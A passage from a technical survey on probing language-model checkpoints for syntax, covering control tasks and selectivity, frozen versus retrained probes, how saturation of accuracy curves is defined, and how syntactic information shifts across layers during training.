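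A "random" baseline can include trained parts that a step-0 checkpoint lacks. The random LSTM layer in Hewitt and Manning's study, which reached a UUAS of 59.8, used ELMo's trained word vectors. A step-0 checkpoint has random word vectors too, so it may well score lower.

Selectivity helps to show what kind of improvement a rise in accuracy reflects. Suppose a linear tagging probe scores 90% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 5,000. On random tags, the same kind of probe scores 62% and then 66%:

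$$90 - 62 = 28 \qquad\qquad 94 - 66 = 28$$

Accuracy has risen by four points and selectivity hasn't changed. We would expect this if individual words had become easier to recognize in the hidden states and nothing else had improved, but the model could also have got better at both syntax and preserving word identity.

These numbers are invented, but Hewitt and Liang found a starker case in ELMo's two layers:

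| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM layer with random weights | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe is less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1, and barely more accurate than on random weights. But its selectivity is highest on layer 2, which suggests that it relies less on recognizing words there. A flat or even falling accuracy curve across checkpoints can therefore hide a real change in what the probe uses.

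The control score depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives further evidence of this. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the paper had suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper's explanation is that hidden states can contain information that helps with the control task. Researchers should therefore run the control at every checkpoint and keep the same random tags throughout, so that differences between random assignments don't add noise to the curve. The method is still in use, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes such a control for MasakhaPOS, a tagging dataset. For dependency arcs, Hewitt and Liang's version randomly assigns each word to attach to itself or to the first or last word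 of the sentence.

Shuffled labels are a different control, because the same word can then have different labels in different places. If the shuffle is complete, a probe should do no better than guessing the most common label, and a higher score on new sentences suggests a mistake in the experiment. A restricted shuffle is more informative. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state into another run of the model will succeed, which happens more often for states from early positions. One of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so position is the only information a probe can still use. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For syntax, one could shuffle the tags among the occurrences of each word. "Love"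 would keep its proportion of noun and verb tags, but the tags would no longer depend on context, so a probe's margin over this control would show how much context contributes.

Researchers can also address the same question with static word vectors instead of random labels. Pimentel and colleagues replaced each hidden state with the word's fixed fastText vector and compared how much uncertainty about the tag remained. In English, 0.39 bits remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that controlling the labels and controlling the hidden states are equivalent as long as the control is random, so the two camps disagree less about controls than about probe size.

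A static baseline has the same score at every checkpoint. If the syntax curve starts below it, part of the early rise may just be the model learning decent word vectors. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) reduced the influence of individual words by subtracting each word's embedding from its hidden state before probing. They also trained a control probe to predict the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same tag, a task that depends on the quality of the hidden states but not on syntax. They used the control probe to compare 32 finished models. Applied across checkpoints, it could show whether a syntax curve rises faster than the general quality of the hidden states.

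A probe that has memorized its training words should do worse on new ones, but new words also tend to be rare, which makes a direct comparison unfair. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) proposes a fairer one. The researcher randomly splits the training sentences into two halves, trains the probe on one half, and compares its accuracy on words that occur only in that half with its accuracy on words that occur only in the other. In a Czech-to-English translation model, a linear probe with 50 training sentences and static embeddings scored 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones. With contextual hidden states and 30,000 sentences, the gap disappeared. The method reveals little about memorization of common words, because they nearly always occur in both halves.

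### Linear probes and random features

A linear probe can do little by itself, but this makes it only partly safer than an MLP, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (October 2026). If a network computes enough random nonlinear features of its input, some linear combination of them will approximate almost any smooth function of that input. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two underlying coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide.

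They suggest also running the prediction backwards, from the property $z$ to the hidden state $f(x)$, to see how much of the hidden state's variance the property accounts for:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x) \rVert^2}$$

They tried this on DINOv3, a Transformer for images, using the positions of people and animals in simple drawings. The ordinary linear probe explained 88% of the variance in the positions with the trained model and 33% with random weights. In the reverse direction, the positions explained 18% of the variance in the trained model's hidden states and 2% with random weights. Training had partly organized the hidden states around positions, but most of their variation had to do with other things.

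These experiments were all on images. A language model has to represent meaning, topic and much else, so syntax would probably explain only a small share of the variance even in a model that relies on it. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure underrates properties stored in low-variance directions. The change in the reverse score between checkpoints would be more informative than its level, and it needn't follow the ordinary probe's curve. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had higher probe scores but lower reverse scores.

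The 33% for random weights came from a probe with a fixed penalty on large weights, and it doubled to 66% when they tuned the penalty. A researcher who tunes a probe on the final checkpoint and uses the same settings everywhere could therefore get an artificially low baseline at step 0, and part of the measured rise would come from the settings. Tuning the probe separately at each checkpoint, including step 0, is safer.

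### Retraining or freezing the probe

Let $A(s,t)$ be the accuracy of a probe trained on checkpoint $s$ and applied to checkpoint $t$. The usual trajectory is $A(t,t)$, with a new probe trained at each checkpoint. The alternative is to train one probe at checkpoint $s$, freeze it, and plot $A(s,t)$ over $t$.

When the hidden states shift during training, a retrained probe adapts to the change, while a frozen one does worse. The difference $A(t,t) - A(s,t)$ thus roughly measures how far the information has moved since checkpoint $s$. In the retrained BERTs described earlier, the probes' directions were about 60 degrees from those of probes trained on the official checkpoints, so a probe trained on one set and then frozen would probably have done much worse on the other.

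A probe trained on the final checkpoint and applied unchanged to earlier ones shows when the finished model's way of encoding syntax appeared, which can be long after the information became decodable. A low score at an early checkpoint may mean that the syntax was missing or that it lay in other directions, and only a probe retrained on that checkpoint can tell these apart. The frozen probe is also no better a guide than a retrained one to what the model uses, because the model's later layers change along with the hidden states they receive, while the frozen probe stays the same.

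A frozen probe can also fail simply because the average or scale of the hidden states has changed. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on drawings in one visual style and tested them on another. After they centred the hidden states in each style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, so the directions the probes had learned partly carried over. But $R^2$, which also penalizes errors of scale, fell as low as −58.8. Similar changes can occur between checkpoints, so a researcher should standardize the hidden states at each checkpoint before applying a frozen probe.

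Computing $A(s,t)$ for every pair of checkpoints takes little more work than computing the usual trajectory, since most of the work is extracting the hidden states and training the probes. For ten checkpoints, ten probes give a hundred scores. If the scores are high only where $s$ and $t$ are close together, the encoding is still changing, even if the retrained curve levelled off long before.

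## Reading accuracy curves: why syntax seems to be learned early

Most published probe trajectories plot the probe's accuracy or F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the probe's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On syntactic tasks, the curve usually climbs steeply near the start of training and then flattens. Published estimates of when it flattens range from 0.5% to 20% of the way through training, and much of that spread comes from how researchers define flattening.

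### Masked models, 2020 to 2023

Chiang and colleagues probed each layer of their ALBERT separately with linear classifiers, using sentences from OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus of news, conversation and web text. The two syntactic tasks were tagging words with 48 parts of speech and naming the type of a given constituent. The two tasks they counted as semantic were semantic role labelling and coreference. Semantic role labelling means identifying the part a phrase plays in an event, such as the giver or the thing given. Coreference means determining whether two expressions refer to the same thing. At layer 8, both syntactic scores rose quickly over the first 100,000 of the million pretraining steps and then fluctuated without improving. The curves for BERT and for ELECTRA, a model trained to detect replaced words, had similar shapes.

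Liu and colleagues let their linear probe mix all of RoBERTa's layers. They mainly report an average over five tasks: tagging, chunking, predicting dependency arcs, labelling those arcs, and recognizing names of people, places and organizations. This average was close to its best by 200,000 steps, or 20% of the run, whereas scores on most of their tests of facts and common sense took more than half the run to get close to theirs.

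Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, asked whether a model must learn linguistic structure to predict words well. They trained a RoBERTa on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia, and compared each checkpoint with their best one, which came after about 450 passes through the text. The best checkpoint had an F1 of 95.1 on tagging and 80.8 on constituents, and a UUAS of 71.9 with the structural probe. All three scores were near these values after 30 to 60 passes, 7% to 13% of the way. Such percentages are a poor guide to how much new text a model needed, because runs differ in how often they repeat their text. This model had already reread its text dozens of times by then, whereas Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa made fewer than three passes over its much larger corpus in the whole run.

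Müller-Eberstein and colleagues could track the rise in the most detail because they had extra early checkpoints. They scored the probes with macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally. On most of their nine tasks, scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 2 million. Tagging passed 90% of its final score within the first 10,000 steps. For dependency relations, the probe had to label each token's relation to its syntactic head from that token's hidden state alone, without having to find the head. Scores on this task kept rising until about step 100,000. The same steep phase appeared when they tested the probes on kinds of text that weren't in the probes' training data, such as tweets.

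The models' pretraining loss began to fall much sooner, at around step 100. So for several hundred steps, the models got better at predicting words while the probes detected hardly any more syntax than at the start.

### Parsing with an adapter

When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tried some larger models with public checkpoints, the probe scores had already converged at the earliest checkpoint available. Matsuda and Asahara gave OLMo-2-7B a harder task. The model receives a sentence with numbered words and writes out a table, first with each word's tag, then with the number of its syntactic head and the relation between them. Instructions and a few examples aren't enough, because the model hasn't learned the definitions of the labels and early checkpoints can't follow a set format. So at each of 24 checkpoints, they froze the model's 7.3 billion weights and trained an adapter with 20 million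 more, separately for each of 33 languages. Each adapter trained on roughly 300,000 to 600,000 words of parsed text, counting repeats, since it went through the smallest treebanks eight or nine times.

Within 1,000 to 2,000 steps, the model's output contained over 90% of the expected words in every language. Before that, a low parsing score may only mean that the model couldn't write the table, so this method can't date any learning in roughly the first 4 to 8 billion tokens. After that, the parsing curves had similar shapes in most languages. English scored highest throughout, and several languages outside the Germanic, Romance and Slavic groups improved more slowly at first.

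The labelled attachment score (LAS) counts a word as correct only if both its head and its relation are right. With the finished model, LAS was 92.4 in English and averaged 86.4 across all 33 languages. It was above 80 in 29 of them and lowest in Lithuanian, at 64.9.

Two relations remained weak. An indirect object (iobj) is the "me" in "she gave me the keys", and a clausal subject (csubj) is a clause that acts as a subject, as in "what she said surprised us". Matsuda and Asahara describe the iobj curve as unstable in 30 of the 33 languages and the csubj curve in 29. The iobj figure overstates the problem because, by their counts, the test sets of nine of those 30 languages, including German, Spanish and Japanese, contain no indirect objects. The English test set has only 25 clausal subjects, so finding or missing one changes the share the model finds by four percentage points.

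Rarity can't fully explain the instability, though. The Polish treebank has 5,311 indirect objects for training, compared with 2,818 in the Bulgarian treebank, yet the Polish curve was the unstable one. Matsuda and Asahara suggest a mixture of scarce data, inconsistent annotation and real difficulty, which seems fair.

A larger concern is that an adapter may teach the model to parse instead of measuring what it already knows. Matsuda and Asahara argue that their adapter is small enough to reduce this risk. It is small compared with the model, but it has about 500 times as many weights as Chiang and colleagues' tagging probe. It also changes the model's internal computation, while a probe only uses the result.

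The results in other languages add to the doubt. Most of OLMo-2's pretraining text had passed a filter that kept only documents rated at least 99% likely to be English, yet the finished model scored 92.1 in Czech and 91.5 in Japanese. The adapters probably learned a good deal of Czech and Japanese grammar from the parsed sentences, although some non-English text will have passed the filter and knowledge of English grammar probably helps.

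The shape of the curve is more reliable than its height. Each adapter is trained from scratch on the same sentences, so a rise from one checkpoint to the next must come from pretraining or from chance, since each point is a single run. The curve measures how much pretraining helps a model learn parsing from a fixed amount of annotated text. Training the same adapter on untrained weights would show how much it can learn without that help.

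### Percentages of what?

Suppose a model's tagging score is 60 before training and peaks at 95 at the end. The model reaches 90% of its maximum score at 85.5, when it has gained 25.5 of the 35 points, or 73% of the improvement. To make 90% of the improvement, it has to reach 91.5.

In general, if the score starts at $s_0$ and its maximum is $s_{\max}$, a model that reaches a share $x$ of the maximum has made this share of the improvement:

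$$\frac{x\,s_{\max} - s_0}{s_{\max} - s_0} = 1 - (1-x)\,\frac{s_{\max}}{s_{\max} - s_0}$$

The two criteria agree only if the score starts at zero. The higher it starts, the less it has to improve to reach a given percentage of the maximum. A starting score of 60 is realistic, since Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' probes scored above 60 on tagging with untrained models. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM reached 97% of the trained model's tagging accuracy when the probe had plenty of training data.

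The choice of criterion also changes when syntax appears to be learned. The last column below gives the time to reach each mark as a multiple of the shortest time, assuming that the remaining distance to 95 shrinks by the same proportion at every step.

| Criterion | Score needed | Share of the improvement | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the maximum | 85.5 | 73% | 1.0 |
| 90% of the improvement | 91.5 | 90% | 1.8 |
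| 97% of the maximum | 92.2 | 92% | 1.9 |
| 97% of the improvement | 94.0 | 97% | 2.7 |

Liu and colleagues define their measure as the number of updates needed to reach a given percentage of the maximum score, but they report that the linguistic probes made 97% of their improvement in the first 20% of training. If they followed their definition, the share was smaller than 97%, and how much smaller depends on the scores at step 0.

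Defining learning by a percentage of the maximum score can give odd results. In one of their reasoning tests, the model has to choose a word such as "never" or "always" to complete "A chicken … has horns". RoBERTa's best score on this test came at step 0, so by this definition it had learned the task before training began.

These are the points at which each group saw the masked models' scores level off:

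| Study | Task | Criterion | Point reached | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | tagging, constituents | no visible improvement afterwards | 100,000 steps | 10% |
| Liu and colleagues | average of five | 97% of the maximum, by their definition | 200,000 steps | 20% |
| Nikoulina and colleagues | tagging, constituents, trees | close to the best checkpoint | 30 to 60 passes | 7–13% |
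| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | tagging | 90% of the final score | 10,000 steps | 0.5% |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | dependency relations | 90% of the final score | about 100,000 steps | 5% |

Liu and colleagues' figure of 20% of training is forty times Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' 0.5%. Counted in steps, the gap is twentyfold, 200,000 against 10,000, because the first run had a million steps and the second had two million. The figures also cover different tasks. The 0.5% is for tagging, the easiest task, while the 20% is for an average that includes finding syntactic heads and recognizing names. For dependency relations, the gap is only about twofold, 200,000 steps against about 100,000. The stricter threshold would produce a difference of about that size in the example above.

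The gap is harder to account for when training is measured in tokens. Liu and colleagues' model had processed about 25 billion tokens by step 200,000, while the MultiBERTs had processed between 1.3 and 13 billion by step 100,000, depending on how full their batches were. None of this shows that RoBERTa learned syntax more slowly than BERT.

### Marking the start and the end

Saturation is easier to compare across studies if researchers define it by improvement over the step-0 baseline. A workable definition is the first checkpoint after which the score stays above $s_0 + 0.95\,(s_{\text{end}} - s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the score at step 0 and $s_{\text{end}}$ is the average over the last few checkpoints. The average is safer than the maximum because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck and some curves peak and then decline. In Chiang and colleagues' ALBERT, semantic role labelling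 peaked at about 150,000 steps and then slipped. If a curve falls a long way after its peak, the researcher should report the peak and the fall separately rather than call it saturation.

Identifying onset requires an estimate of noise. One can train the probe several times at step 0 with different random seeds, then define onset as the first checkpoint whose score exceeds the baseline by, say, two standard deviations and stays above that threshold. A sensitive test will then give an earlier onset than a noisy one on the same model, so two onsets are comparable only if the tests have similar noise.

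Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, avoid thresholds by looking for the steepest rise. For a score $M$ at checkpoints $t_1, t_2, \dots$, they find the interval with the largest

$$\frac{M(t_{i+1}) - M(t_i)}{\log t_{i+1} - \log t_i}$$

and take its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. They applied this to the selectivity of linear probes at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, from step 1 to step 143,000, on twelve tasks including tags, dependency relations and a word's depth in the tree.

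This definition works only if the checkpoints are spaced roughly evenly on the logarithmic scale, as theirs were. Pythia's last two checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a difference of only 0.007 in natural logarithms. A random change of half a point between them gives a slope of about 70, while a real rise of 30 points between steps 1,000 and 10,000 gives a slope of 13. With every checkpoint included, the formula could easily place the "transition" at the end of training.

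### Does syntax come first?

Much of learning has diminishing returns, so an early plateau doesn't by itself show that syntax is special. For example, a score might start to rise at step 1,000 of a million-step run and gain the same amount each time the number of steps grows tenfold. It would make two thirds of its gain in the first 10% of the run, and on a linear axis it would look like a steep rise followed by a long, nearly flat stretch. To show that syntax is learned first, a study therefore has to compare it with other tasks on the same model.

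Chiang and colleagues made that comparison and concluded that ALBERT develops syntax and semantics at the same time, because all four curves had similar shapes. Nikoulina and colleagues concluded the opposite from their RoBERTa, where semantic role labelling and named entity recognition kept improving after the syntactic scores levelled off.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies probe the layers. Chiang and colleagues probed one layer at a time, and they suggest that the later decline in semantic role labelling accuracy reflects a loss of information from particular layers. If that information moved to other layers, a probe with access to every layer might have kept improving.

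Another difference is that Chiang and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on when the scores rise, while Nikoulina and colleagues base theirs mainly on when the scores stop rising. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' results are compatible with both conclusions. On most of their tasks, whether syntactic or semantic, scores increased the most between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then settled at different times.

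The order in which the labels settle doesn't follow the line between syntax and semantics either. Part-of-speech tagging and identifying the topic of a newsgroup message both settled within 10,000 steps. Dependency relations and coreference both took until about 100,000, and name recognition was still improving after that. A better summary is that labels settle early if the word itself gives most of the answer, and later if the probe needs more context or knowledge of many particular names. Topic fits this well, since words like "goalie" or "orbit" reveal it.

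Liu and colleagues compared a "linguistic" group of tests, which includes recognizing names, with tests of facts, common sense and reasoning. Their results are good evidence that the linguistic labels settle before most facts, but they don't bear on whether syntax precedes semantics. They also conflict with the results of Chiang and colleagues, who found that knowledge of facts fluctuates rather than steadily improving. For example, ALBERT completed "Hamburg airport is named after" correctly at 200,000 steps, but not at 100,000, 500,000 or a million. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to their wider choice of tests. Accuracy on the set of facts that Chiang and colleagues drew on also levelled off quickly in Liu and colleagues' own RoBERTa, while accuracy on other sets kept rising.

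### What still improves

A single score for all tags or all relations can hide late learning. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues split their scores by class and found that most parts of speech stopped changing much after 10,000 steps, but nouns kept improving. Dependency relations for function words such as articles had converged by then, but nominal relations had not. Relations that attach whole clauses converged towards step 100,000, and modifiers made some of their larger gains from that step on.

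Müller-Eberstein and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that there are few articles and pronouns, while new nouns keep appearing during training. The second is that the late gains on clauses and modifiers may come from better use of distant context, since these relations often span many words. The second explanation fits the timing of later gains in sentiment and inference, but they present it as a hypothesis.

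Matsuda and Asahara found a similar order in English with OLMo-2-7B. Auxiliaries, conjunctions such as "and", determiners and pronouns came first, then verbs and particles, then nouns, adjectives and adverbs. Proper nouns and subordinating conjunctions such as "because" came last. Among the relations, the root of the sentence and its subject came early, along with adverbs and adjectives that modify another word, followed by objects and then most kinds of clause. French and Czech differed in the details, but function words also tended to come early and clauses late.

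ALBERT also learned function words before content words in a test that used no probe. Chiang and colleagues hid words and checked whether the model could restore them. Determiners and prepositions approached their final accuracy first, followed by verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and proper nouns, in roughly that order. Frequency explains some of this. The model learned the 50th to 99th most common tokens faster than rarer ones, but showed no clear difference between tokens ranked around 300 and around 1,600. Guessing a hidden noun is also harder than labelling a visible one, so the agreement with the other two studies is only suggestive.

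Such differences can vanish from the main curve because it averages over all words. Clausal subjects make up 25 of the 25,094 words in the English test set that Matsuda and Asahara used. If a model went from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right, its LAS would rise by only 0.1 points. The same change would add as much as 2.8 points to macro-F1 over the 36 relations that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used. A model can therefore learn a good deal about rare constructions while its accuracy over all words stays nearly flat.

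Fine-tuning, which trains the whole model further on a task, is another way to study the late stages of pretraining. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fine-tuned their models from steps 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 2 million. For most tasks, the largest gains came from pretraining between steps 1,000 and 20,000, which roughly matches the probe results. But the model labelled dependency relations substantially better when fine-tuned from the final checkpoint than from step 20,000. For tagging, fine-tuning could reach the final score even from random weights, so the tagging scores can't be used to measure what pretraining contributed.

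Scores on broader benchmarks also flatten. GLUE is a collection of English tasks such as judging paraphrase, sentiment and grammaticality. Chiang and colleagues' ALBERT averaged 80.23 on GLUE when fine-tuned from the checkpoint at 250,000 steps and 81.50 from the one at a million. MNLI and QNLI, two inference tasks with large training sets, were exceptions and continued to benefit from pretraining.

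Liu and colleagues measured how much pretraining a model needed to reach 97% of its best score on each of eight such tasks. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, it needed 16% of pretraining, slightly less than on their linguistic probes. Sentiment classification took 32%, and a set of pronoun puzzles that require common sense took longer than any of the probes. A model whose syntax scores have levelled off can therefore be nearly ready for some uses but far from ready for others.

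### Why a curve goes flat

The simplest explanation is that the model has learned all there is to learn about the labels. For the tags of function words this is plausible, since they are few and frequent, and different tests agree that they come early. For dependency relations it is probably wrong, because fine-tuned labelling kept improving long after the probe's curve had nearly levelled off. (Fine-tuning also depends on how well the weights adapt, so the extra gain needn't all be syntactic information.)

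Wang and colleagues found another sign that changes can continue while a probe's accuracy curve is flat. They measured how much of the gradient of the prediction loss falls along the directions a probe uses, compared with a control probe. In Pythia-1B, this quantity mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 for the syntactic and semantic labels, usually no later than the steepest rise in selectivity. It then declined but stayed positive for tags and dependency relations, while for a word's depth in the tree it kept fluctuating late in training. The loss therefore remained sensitive to these directions, but this doesn't show that the model was still adding syntactic information to them.

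An accuracy curve can also be flat because accuracy has little room to rise. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, accuracy on inflection was already high at step 1, after a single update, while selectivity made most of its gain over the first few checkpoints. On a second task, identifying a word's base form (such as "walk" for "walked"), accuracy fell during training while selectivity slowly increased. Someone who saw only the accuracy curves would conclude that the model learned nothing about inflection and lost information about base forms.

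An accuracy curve can also be flat because the probe is insensitive to changes in the hidden states. Nikoulina and colleagues damaged RoBERTa by removing a share of its weights and retraining the rest, then measured tagging accuracy. Accuracy on words that were frequent in the probe's own training data hardly changed until more than 40% of the weights were gone, while accuracy on words that were rare in that data fell sooner. The probe had seen enough examples of the common words to make up for worse hidden states. During pretraining, the hidden states could likewise improve without raising the probe's accuracy on common words.

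More powerful probes make this worse. In a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, MLP probes scored much higher than linear probes on an untrained RoBERTa, and on some tasks almost as high as they did at any later checkpoint. They switched to linear probes because the MLP curves couldn't reflect the learning process.

Researchers can separate these explanations with checks that take fairly little compute. If the score at step 0 is close to the final one, the test has little room to show learning, and they need harder items or a control task. If the flat part of the curve starts to slope upward when they train the probe on fewer sentences, or score it only on words missing from its training data, the original probe was not sensitive enough to detect later learning. If the curve for each class stays flat under all these checks, that is better evidence that the model has finished learning those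 labels. Researchers can also check codelength, which kept shrinking for part-of-speech tags in Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' models after F1 had converged.

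## Tracking where in the network syntax is found

Researchers can probe a twelve-layer Transformer at thirteen points: the embeddings, usually numbered layer 0, and the output of each layer. Syntactic information can shift between these points during training, so two groups that probe different layers of the same checkpoints can get differently shaped curves.

### One layer, the best layer or a mix

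Suppose researchers probe a four-layer model for parts of speech at two checkpoints. They train one probe on each layer and another on a weighted mix of all the layers. These numbers are invented:

| Layer | Accuracy, step 20,000 | Accuracy, step 200,000 | Weight in the mix, step 20,000 | Weight in the mix, step 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 62% | 78% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 74% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
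| 2 | 85% | 94% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 92% | 92% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The best layer scores 94% at both checkpoints, but it is layer 4 at the first and layer 2 at the second. Someone who probed only layer 4 would conclude that the model had lost syntactic information, while someone who probed only layer 1 would see a large gain. Like the best-layer score, the mixing probe's score would probably stay flat, slightly above 94% because the probe can combine information from different layers.

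The mixing weights show the change that the best score hides. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, summarize such weights by their centre of gravity, the sum of each layer's number times its weight:

$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{l=0}^{L} l\,c_l$$

Here $c_l$ is the weight on layer $l$, and the weights sum to one. For the two checkpoints in the example:

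$$0(0.05) + 1(0.10) + 2(0.15) + 3(0.30) + 4(0.40) = 2.90$$

$$0(0.10) + 1(0.30) + 2(0.35) + 3(0.15) + 4(0.10) = 1.85$$

The centre of gravity has dropped by about one layer.

The centre of gravity doesn't show how the weights are spread across layers, though. If half the weight is on layer 0 and half on layer 4, the centre of gravity is 2, even though the probe ignores layer 2. Early in the MultiBERTs' training, the probe for dependency relations similarly puts large weights on both early and late layers. The probe also learns the weights from its training sentences, so they don't show which layers matter for new sentences, as *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out.

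Tenney and colleagues also measured how much the probe's score on held-out sentences improved with each additional layer it could access. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest improvements on many tasks came from layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights, which show how much the probe relies on each layer, were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attribute this gap to easy cases, which a probe can guess from shallow cues. For example, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. The largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that improved the score, where the probe could label the hard cases too. So even in a fully trained model, most labels can become decodable well below the layers that a mixing probe relies on most.

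### How the layers change during training

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tracked the centre of gravity in five 12-layer MultiBERTs. Between steps 100 and 1,000, it dropped into the lower half of the network on all nine tasks, which suggests that context first becomes useful in the layers nearest the embeddings. It then climbed until about step 10,000, while the probe scores rose most steeply. Between then and about step 500,000, the centres for different tasks moved apart. Those for parts of speech and dependency relations settled in the middle layers, the one for topic moved down, and those for sentiment and inference moved up.

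The layers thus kept changing long after the syntactic scores had nearly levelled off. Tenney and colleagues had found an order in the finished BERT, with parts of speech in the lowest layers, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that this order emerges quite late, so a model whose training is stopped early may not have it. Each task was found at a similar depth in all five seeds, even though the directions that the probes found were nearly perpendicular between seeds.

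Chiang and colleagues plotted separate curves for ALBERT's layers. On tagging, the layers near the output started out worse than those near the input, then improved sharply and overtook them, and finally declined. The other three tasks showed similar trends. Chiang and colleagues infer that the last layers learn faster. All of ALBERT's layers share the same weights, so the last layers can't be acquiring better weights sooner. Layer 8 performs the same operation as layer 1, on input that has already been through it seven times, and the differences between the curves must come from that repetition.

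In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained XLM-R, a 12-layer masked language model covering about 100 languages, for 1.5 million steps and saved 39 checkpoints. By step 20,000, a probe on the final layer that decides whether a dependency arc links two words had reached at least 98% of its best score in every language. Later in training, the final layer's scores fell in many languages and on several tasks, although the model kept getting better at predicting text in every language. Other layers were still improving, which made the final layer's decline easier to interpret.

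Blevins and colleagues then probed the other layers on labelling arcs in Czech, English, Hindi and Japanese. Lower layers improved late in training, and the best of them beat the final layer by an average of 7.59 percentage points. The average layer number, weighted by how well each layer did, fell by between 1.08 layers in Hindi and 2.79 in Japanese. These drops aren't comparable with drops in a centre of gravity. In the four-layer example, even the worst layers have fairly high accuracy, so the average weighted by accuracy falls by only 0.15 layers, while the centre of gravity falls by 1.05.

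The last layer's probing scores can also decline in autoregressive models. Gjinika, Arici and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, probed Pythia for the ability to spot errors such as "Deborah isn't laughed by this hospital". They scored each layer by how much its hidden states reduced the codelength of the labels. In the models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, the last layer's scores on all but one task fell after about 150 to 180 billion tokens, roughly halfway through training. The middle and other upper layers of the 160-million-parameter model did not show this fall. In the 410-million-parameter model, the last layer's scores held steady, but those of the middle and upper layers declined slightly on the passive sentences.

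Accuracy would have hidden much of the difference between layers. On one task, the layers of the fully trained 160-million-parameter model averaged 97.55% accuracy, but the labels compressed by a factor of 2.1 in the worst layer and 10 in the best.

Gjinika and colleagues suggest that the last layer specializes in the pretraining task and loses other linguistic information. This is plausible, since the model uses that layer's output directly to predict a token. Such specialization would make the last layer a poor choice for a study that can probe only one layer.

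### From context to stored categories

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dual Process Learning* that when syntax becomes decodable in lower layers, the model has changed how it identifies a word's part of speech, rather than just moving the same computation to earlier layers. In "I will mail the letter", identifying "mail" as a verb requires attention to other words, such as "will". But "sofa" is nearly always a noun, so the model can store that fact in the word's embedding, where a probe can find it at layer 0.

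Anand and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of three MultiBERTs seeds at 24 checkpoints. They tested for names, coarse and fine parts of speech, dependency relations, the starts and ends of phrases, a word's depth in the parse tree and the distance between words in the tree. In every case, probes on the later layers did well first, and probes on the earlier layers caught up as training went on. Anand and colleagues call this the pushdown phenomenon. Anand's project page, *learning dynamics*, gives rough ranges of layers 8 to 12 early in training, 4 to 8 in the middle and 1 to 3 late.

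Names moved down first, followed by the starts of phrases, parts of speech, the ends of phrases, dependency relations, depth and finally distance. Names may have moved first partly because most words aren't names, so a probe can be accurate at any layer by rarely predicting one. Dependency relations, depth and distance never became fully decodable from the embeddings, which we would expect because they depend on the rest of the sentence.

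This downward movement may not conflict with the climb that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found in the same family of models, because the climb ended at about step 10,000 and Anand and colleagues' first trained checkpoint is at step 20,000. The methods also measure different things, since a lower layer can become good enough for its own probe while a probe that mixes layers still gives more weight to the middle ones.

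To find out how the model determines a word's category, Anand and colleagues trained probes to tell nouns from adjectives in newspaper text and then applied them to sentences like "The dog is happy". They compared layer 7, where context is available, with layer 0, where it isn't. Layer 7's advantage shrank to a negligible level during training, faster for common words than for rare ones. They also swapped the noun and adjective, as in "The happy is dog". The layer-7 probe tended to label each word by its position early in training and by its usual category later.

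In the third test, they replaced the embeddings of both words with random vectors, so the category could be inferred only from position. Accuracy at layer 7 rose early in training and then fell to chance. At the peak, the middle layers were the most accurate, while the very early and very late layers stayed near chance throughout.

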